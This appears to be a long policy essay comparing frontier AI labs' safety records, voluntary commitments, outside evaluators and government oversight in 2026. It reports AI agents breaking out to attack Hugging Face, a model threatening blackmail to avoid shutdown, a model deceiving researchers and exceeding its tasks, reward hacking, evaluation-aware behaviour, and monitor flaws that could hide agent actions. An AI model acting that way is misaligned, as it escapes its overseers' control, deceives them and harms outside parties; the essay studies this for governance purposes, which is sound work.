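The labs' ranking depends partly on what the graders count. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind on safety frameworks because it makes more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring released models. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also looks at research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

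### What public documents leave out

All three studies depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues gave no credit where they found no public evidence, although most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A lab may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, so a zero for protecting weights could mean that its security is poor or that it has not disclosed its measures. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much labs spend to protect their weights, because labs rarely disclose it.

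Written promises can also make a company look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good or the company followed it. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, despite having promised to share such results. OpenAI could earn the White House point for advancing safety research by publishing some, even though its Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

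A lab may also score higher if it had help drafting its framework. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third for its framework with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write that framework.

The incidents of 2026 show how much a public record can omit. OpenAI shared the top grade for risk assessment, a C+, in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence up to June 3. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had reached the internet without permission, but it had not told the public. The reviewers did spot a related weakness, which was that outsiders finished testing OpenAI's model only after the company had used it widely in-house. The institute still listed the summer edition as current in early December, so its grades did not yet reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

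Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, and a developer cannot easily stop users who run a model themselves from removing its safeguards. But a developer of open models can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised one at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and the index found none two years later.

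Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. In late 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a tracker that compares how models behave as agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's agents were attempting something similar when they attacked Hugging Face. In the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

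But other Google models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. How careful a lab looks can therefore depend on the test. OpenAI's low figure also needs outside confirmation, because Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

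The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It is useful for judging misuse by customers, but much less so for judging how a lab handles models it has not released. Behavioural tests may also become less reliable as models improve. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. If they do, outsiders cannot be sure how a lab's models act at other times, even if the lab publishes every result.

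### Do other labs copy the careful ones?

Defenders of the labs argue that the labs differ too much to be judged as a group. They also think a careful lab does more good than its own record shows. It can prove that a precaution is affordable, so that customers and staff begin to expect it and rivals copy it. Supporters call this a race to the top, and Anthropic built its strategy on it. If critics drove the careful lab out of business, they argue, less careful companies would inherit its customers and researchers.

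Some practices have spread, such as publishing a safety framework. Anthropic described its framework as the first public commitment of its kind, and twelve companies had published one by the time of SaferAI's study. Imitation was only part of the cause, because companies had also promised governments at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, and California now requires large developers to do so. When Stelling and colleagues checked, six companies that had made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), had still not kept it.

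Embedded evaluators are a better example, because no law required them. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September 2026, and OpenAI had announced its own by November. OpenAI may have copied the idea in a weaker form. Zvi called its evaluators "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195* and, a few weeks later in *AI #197*, credited the company with "at least some form" of the practice.

Labs have been slower to copy practices that help people challenge management. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Anthropic's framework was the only one of twelve to describe in detail a senior executive responsible for overseeing risk, and eight companies scored zero on this. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. The index's reviewers criticised Meta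 for enforcing such an agreement.

A calculation by Stelling and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much companies copy each other's safety commitments. A company that adopted the best version of every commitment made by any of the twelve would score 54%. If the race to the top had fully worked, every company would score close to that, but the median is a third of it and even Anthropic is 20 points short. The gap is widest in governance, where the best combined score is 75% and the median is 20%, although companies could borrow methods such as internal audits from banking and aviation.

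This test has limits. It shows only one moment, so copying may still be under way. Also, companies outside the five leading labs got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. A strict promise may require little of such a company if it never builds a model dangerous enough to trigger the promise.

Labs can also follow one another in weakening their safety commitments. In 2025 xAI rewrote its safety framework, changing several commitments from what it "would" do to what it "may" do. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and allowed itself to weigh its risks against those its competitors were already creating. Stelling and colleagues found that neither company gave a clear justification. OpenAI had added a clause about competitors that April, and Anthropic had already said in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if rivals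 lacked equivalent ones.

One of the index's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened theirs first, so the careful lab seems more likely to have followed its rivals than to have set their standard. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement.

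xAI and Meta have moved in opposite directions. xAI had several stronger frameworks to copy, yet it fell from fourth to seventh in the index, and reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. The reviewers noticed its change in attitude after it had reshuffled its leadership, so the example of other labs may have had little to do with it.

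Careful labs seem better at showing that a safety practice is possible than at getting rivals to adopt it. Lawmakers can then require the practice from everyone, as California did with safety frameworks in SB 53. The law lets the state fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, so the fine alone would not deter a large lab.

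### The least careful lab

Suppose five labs are building powerful AI, and the race to the top works on all but one. Over some period, four of them each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the fifth has a 10% chance. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 86.5%, so the combined risk is about 13.5%.

| Change | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| The four careful labs halve their risk | 11.8% |
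| The four careful labs eliminate their risk | 10.0% |
| The careless lab halves its risk | 8.7% |

The public would gain more if the careless lab halved its risk than if the other four became perfectly safe. The numbers behind this comparison are invented, and nobody knows how to convert a C+ or an F into a probability. The narrow range of grades for existential safety might suggest that labs barely differ on the largest risks, in which case no single lab would matter this much.

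The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, so a catastrophe at one lab does not change the chance of one at another. But labs use similar methods, and an unnoticed flaw might affect several of them at once. In the extreme case, where the careful labs fail only when the careless one does, the combined risk would be 10%. Halving the risk at the careful labs would leave that total unchanged, while halving it at the careless lab would cut it to 5%.

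The result depends more on how capable the careless lab is. A careless company with a weak model may be less dangerous than a careful company with a strong one, and the Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its index even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose the companies. If the careless lab's risk were 2% instead of 10%, the combined risk would be 5.9%. Halving the careless lab's risk would reduce that to 4.9%, but halving the risk at the other four labs would reduce it to 3.9%. When the careless lab's risk is below about 4%, halving it reduces the combined risk less than halving the risk at the other four.

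If one lab's lead were so large that only its models could cause a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 1% with a careful leader and 10% with a careless one. Defenders would then be right that it matters enormously who leads, and critics should hesitate before weakening a careful leader. The benefit of a careful leader would last only until the careless lab caught up, which could take just a few months. The careless lab's 10% risk would then return unless someone had used the time to build defences or pass a law.

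A careful lab can use the same arithmetic to test whether it should be in the race at all. With only three careful labs and the careless one, the combined risk would be 12.7%, so the fourth careful lab adds almost a percentage point. It would offset this if its example brought the careless lab's risk down from 10% to about 9.1%. That is a modest requirement, and a defender could reasonably believe that Anthropic meets it. But another competitor might also make the careless lab hurry, as the race model in "Racing to the Precipice" usually predicts, and then the careful lab would add its own risk and increase the careless lab's too. The record of what labs have copied does not show which effect is larger.

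### Judging a firm and judging the arrangement

Even if Anthropic deserved the top grade in every study, it could not stop xAI from training a dangerous model. xAI's other shareholders could not outvote Musk either. Each lab mostly decides how much risk to take, and the public bears the total. The lab that accepts the most risk adds the most to that total, and it doesn't need its rivals' consent.

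Someone who calls Anthropic unfit needs evidence about Anthropic, such as its abandoned promise to pause or the break-ins by its models, and xAI's failing grade is irrelevant to that charge. It is easier to criticize the arrangement that lets each firm choose how careful to be, because the critic only has to show that labs differ in how careful they are and that nothing forces the least careful to improve. Defenders rightly cite the wide range of scores to rebut a blanket verdict on the firms, but that range also strengthens the case against letting each firm choose.

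Rost rated six ways of governing AI, including European law and the UK's AI Security Institute, and gave the labs' voluntary commitments the lowest rating for institutional design. Yet Rost treats those commitments as what actually governs the most capable systems. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses for others to test.

A binding minimum standard would target the risk from labs that have not followed the careful labs' example. If it cut the careless lab's risk from 10% to 2% and required nothing new of the other four, the combined risk would fall from 13.5% to 5.9%. The careful labs could stay in business and keep setting an example, so a person who admires Anthropic has good reason to want such a rule. A ban on private labs would also remove the careless one, but this argument does not require a ban.

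The rule would have to cover the careless lab, whichever country it was in. The three companies that failed the index are American, Chinese and French, and the French one, Mistral, came last even though the EU has gone further than most governments in regulating AI. If the careless lab in the example were abroad, and an American law halved the risk at the four careful labs, the combined risk would fall only to 11.8%.

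## The argument that only the labs have the expertise

Someone has to judge whether a lab meets a binding minimum standard, and most of the people qualified to do so work at the labs. A lab's staff watched its newest model train, know where it failed, and have the computing power to study it before outsiders see it. Defenders conclude that the labs should keep making decisions about pausing and release, because a public body would know less. It might hold back a harmless model, or approve a dangerous one because it passed the wrong test.

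Many critics accept the premise. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, though they want independent organisations to verify the companies' work. But a gap in knowledge cannot justify leaving the labs in charge if policy could close it, or if the people who know most could advise while someone else decides.

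### The size of the gap

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the best-resourced public bodies in the field. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, including lawyers and policy officials. In 2024 the US Congress allotted up to $10 million to set up the institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

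Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing alone in the first half of 2026, about $49 million a day. AISI's yearly budget would have covered less than two days of that. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the money went on building and running models, and an inspector can find faults in a model without building a rival. But inspectors have to hire people the labs also want. In 2025 AISI advertised most of its technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic was offering more than $300,000 for many research posts, not counting shares.

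Government testers see unreleased models mostly because the labs let them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in allowing CAISI to review models before release (Claims Journal, *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that CAISI cannot make a lab report an incident or punish one that refuses. The EU has more power on paper, because its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code.

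The gap is therefore real, and widest for models that a lab uses internally and has not released. But the labs' lead over outsiders is weak evidence that they understand their own systems well. OpenAI had all the agents' records and still took nine days to connect them to the attack on Hugging Face.

### What outsiders have found

AISI's work shows that a public body can find faults in frontier models. By the end of 2025 its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined. They also measured improvement in the safeguards against biological misuse, which took them about 10 minutes to defeat in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A buyer or a minister could not have learned of this difference from the companies' assurances that both models were protected.

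The institute has also criticised how researchers test for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI found that many such tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led researchers to exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known test at Anthropic, a model threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Most news coverage left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. AISI did not need a lab's computers or secrets to make this criticism. Weak tests are a problem for both sides, though, because a regulator that relied on them would also make bad decisions.

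Small outside teams have also found problems inside the labs. In March 2026 an employee of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar result at OpenAI after a three-week effort by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using passages withheld from the public and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

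These reviewers had an easier job than the labs, because finding one hole in a monitoring system takes less work than building the system. A regulator could use the same advantage by letting a lab design the precautions and concentrating on finding where they fail.

The volume of material is a harder problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, later wrote that the AI the reviewers used to analyse the record often left out key details, or was wrong or overconfident. More staff would help, but a lab with billions of transcripts cannot have people read them all either.

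### Whether policy could close it

Access can make up for a shortage of staff. To measure how thoroughly a model has been tested, Mehta proposes multiplying each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access. Full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1, and ordinary use through a public interface 0.2. For equally independent testers, 1,000 hours through the interface would count the same as 200 hours with full access. Mehta calls the weights illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ratio. If it is anywhere near five to one, a law requiring full access could help a public institute as much as hiring several times as many testers.

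Governments could also pay more, and not every expert wants the highest salary. Jade Leung, who argued in 2018 that states were ill-equipped to govern AI, later left OpenAI and became AISI's chief technology officer. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, now runs AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so there is also money for this work outside government. Freedman and Hadfield argue that outside organisations already have much of the technical talent they need but lack a system that requires their work. Freedman has an interest in that conclusion because he runs Fathom, which promotes such a system, but METR's findings support it.

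If a ministry hires the ten people who best understand a lab's monitoring, the lab will have to run its next model without them. Training more specialists would avoid this but would take years.

Some secrecy is justified, because every outsider with access gives thieves another possible way in. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A government could reduce the risk by making testers work on a lab's premises and meet security standards, as bank inspectors do. Labs can fairly ask for such conditions. But a lab that keeps outsiders away from a model for reasons other than security cannot then cite their ignorance of it as a reason to make the decision alone.

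Some of the gap in expertise between labs and outsiders would remain under any policy. A lab always has a new model before anyone else can test it, and what testers learned from the last model may not apply to the next. Outsiders can start learning about a model sooner by working inside the lab throughout training, but they will still depend on the lab's engineers to explain it.

### Advice and authority

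Suppose a lab's experts estimate a 0.1% chance that a new model will cause a $20 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $20 billion. If releasing the model would bring society $35 billion in benefits, someone who cared only about expected value would approve it. At a 0.2% risk, the expected harm would be $40 billion, and the same person would reject it.

The best available estimate of the risk matters a great deal, and the lab is probably the best place to get it. But two people who both accepted a 0.1% chance of catastrophe could still disagree about releasing the model, because one of them thought no commercial benefit could justify that risk. Knowing how the model works does not settle that disagreement. The lab also profits from the release, so it has a reason to prefer a low estimate, and such an estimate would be hard to prove wrong.

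Governments often rely on experts without giving them the final decision. Courts hear engineers and doctors as witnesses, and private contractors help design American nuclear weapons without deciding how many the country should have. A public authority could get advice from a lab in the same way and ask METR or a rival lab for a second opinion.

If an official cannot tell whether a lab's advice is good, the lab can end up making the decision. An official who approves everything the lab recommends has a legal power but is not using it. This is the most serious difficulty for critics who want a regulator, and it has already occurred in American aviation.

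### Boeing's 737 MAX

Freedman and Hadfield write that if Boeing found a structural problem during testing, it would not decide alone whether the plane was ready to fly. The 737 MAX complicates that comparison, because Boeing employees made many of the regulator's decisions.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own aircraft on its behalf, partly because it has far fewer engineers than the industry. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. The delegated work included the safety assessment of MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. During development, Boeing let the software move part of the tail about four times as far as first planned. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on two flights,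 in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did certification work for the FAA. A House committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the employees in this role who responded to Boeing's own survey had perceived such pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own experts.

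Boeing caused some of the FAA's ignorance. In a 2021 settlement it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed did not know about the software's wider role. Boeing's greater knowledge of the plane did not make its judgement safe to rely on, because the company also controlled what the regulator learned.

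The MAX case is weaker evidence against using a company's experts at all. US airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash, while the FAA continued to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. After the MAX crashes, Congress kept this system but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those employees.

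The comparison with AI also fails in ways that matter for a regulator. The FAA had detailed standards and decades of accident investigations to work from, while AISI found that many tests for scheming lacked basic controls. An AI regulator that refused to delegate might have no better tests of its own. Aviation authorities could also ground the MAX, which stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. A certificate issued before release would come too late to prevent harm that a model does while the lab is still testing it, as happened at Hugging Face, so outsiders would need to be inside the lab earlier.

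### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

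The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control", but The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

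Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work there. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's six employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

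OpenAI named four assessors a month later. The table compares the main arrangements at the two labs.

| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
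| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Restricted contact with employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

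OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff were due to begin six weeks of work in early December. OpenAI decides whether they can see more than the agreed material. It also approves each of them, whereas in aviation the regulator, the FAA, now has to approve the Boeing employees who act for it.

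Apollo, which has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

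What evaluators assess matters as much as the access they get. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. That check was the first task in Amodei's pledge, and it is the one for which an outsider most needs to read messages and question staff.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. All three objected that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They may resent OpenAI, and it may have had good reason to fire them, but the firings might still make another employee hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem.

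The evaluators have some useful protections. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff learned in conversation, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation. The committee can halt a release, although it is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

Labs pay some outside evaluators but not others. METR's *Featured Research* says it takes no payment for its evaluations, though labs give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator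 with other business at stake has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have such ties.

Refusing a lab's money does not make an evaluator fully independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to lab employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The objection about social ties is hard to act on, because a rule against evaluators with friends at a lab would exclude many of the people who understand the technology. The objection about authority is stronger. A bank supervisor can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, and the bank cannot dismiss the supervisor. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a finding, but it cannot order the company to do anything.

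A legal duty to commission audits would make evaluators harder to remove. MINT Research reports that from January 1, 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. A lab covered by that law could replace an auditor it disliked but would still need one to operate.

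## Whether labs have been more careful than governments

A legally backed auditor can make a lab only as careful as the government wants it to be. Defenders of the labs say governments often want less caution than the labs do. In 2026 Anthropic refused military uses that the Pentagon demanded, and both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models that no American law stopped them from releasing. President Trump rejected new guardrails. The strength of this defence depends on who wanted more caution in each episode and what they lost by it.

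### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic let the US military use Claude for most purposes, including combat support, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

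Amodei gave his reasons in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said agencies can legally buy data that private firms have collected about Americans, and AI now makes it practical to analyse that data in bulk. On weapons, he objected only to those that fire without any human involvement. He thought current models were too unreliable to power them, and worried that one person might command millions of drones with no soldiers able to refuse. He did not permanently rule out such weapons, and said Anthropic had offered to help develop prototypes. The Pentagon told CBS that it had agreed to both restrictions in principle. Amodei replied that the Pentagon's wording contained exceptions, such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", that left it free to do as it liked.

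On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the government had never used this label against an American company. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed the figure.

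Anthropic was more cautious than the Pentagon about these two uses, and it suffered for it. Its refusal may not have prevented either one, because Amodei offered to keep Claude running while the military switched to a competitor that would allow both uses.

The Pentagon also argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, added in November that its suppliers develop weapons and cannot rely on a product whose terms forbid doing so. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes him, also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. That makes it harder to believe the models were an urgent danger, although the removal order allowed time for a replacement.

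Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down the broader designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the second designation covers manipulation by "any person", while the law behind the first concerns an adversary. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after delivery.

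That ruling does not mean that the Pentagon was the more careful party, because the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour on national security grounds (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably grant a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

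### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave access to selected companies and other organisations so they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. No law required Anthropic to restrict access in this way. Even Michael, whose department had blacklisted Anthropic, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May and said the whole government was dealing with it.

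The decision cost Anthropic some sales, though perhaps not many, since demand already exceeded its computing capacity. It also gave defenders a head start, which would have lasted until roughly August if open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated.

Anthropic also chose who received it. A hospital or foreign government left off the list had nobody to appeal to. An official making the same choice might have favoured political allies, but courts and legislators could have demanded an explanation.

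Restricting a model's sale does not restrict what it does during testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that a later model, Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access. Even a lab that wants to be careful can act only on the dangers it detects. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended.

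### The pauses, and whether they have ended

| What the lab held back | What prompted it | Where it stood in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking ability | Ended after two weeks, by August 18 |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Still on hold on August 18; OpenAI's reinforcement learning on frontier models was running again from October 1 |
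| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet in September | Ended on October 1, after 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Three break-ins by its models | Ended by August 31 |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same | Most were running again by August 31, but some were still awaiting review or better monitoring |
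| Anthropic: training of its next model | Precaution, according to Amodei | Delayed until at least January 2027 |

Labs took five of these seven steps after security failures of their own. Stopping after an accident is better than carrying on, as OpenAI did in June and July, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement than stopping beforehand.

The August measures required substantial resources. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring will continue long after the two-week pause, so it may be the bigger sacrifice. Helen Toner, who had written that OpenAI failed to govern itself, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that labs need to give themselves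 "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because somebody makes them.

OpenAI itself decided when its September pause had lasted long enough. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its training environment, and they found ways to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and concluded that agents had no trivial way to escape undetected by its monitors, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither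 group had verified this.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before it could harm any customers. The model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. No American regulator had ordered OpenAI to withhold the model. But businesses dislike software that exceeds its instructions, so a lab interested only in profit might have made the same decision. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it had a replacement ready within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

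Anthropic's latest delay is the best example of a lab slowing down without an accident to force it. Amodei announced it on November 30, but news reports differ on what was delayed. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says the company delayed training by at least six weeks, while Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) says it paused the general release of new advanced models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic: Βάζει φρένο στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) gives the clearest account. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, usually the first stage of turning research into a product, from November to January. It is using the time to protect its model weights better and raise its alignment standards, and has moved dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring.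 Amodei said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted the decision, and that he might extend the delay.

This counts against thezvi's conclusion that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. However, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new model, to guard against theft of its weights. The two announcements could describe the same delay, at least in part.

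The cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. It warned investors in the prospectus that pauses could postpone revenue and help competitors, but its shares were up 8% at $99 on the day of the announcement, adding nearly $100 billion to its value. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have expected a six-week delay to do much damage, though a year's delay would be a harder test.

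### What governments did

The European Union can bind AI companies to rules they dislike, which no lab can do by being careful itself. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $138 million, less than one day of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue and could exceed $1 billion. The power to order a model withdrawn is a stronger threat than either fine. By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how well it uses them. The EU has also agreed to scale back other parts of the Act.

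The United States has been less consistent. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. American officials test some models before release, but only because the labs agree to it.

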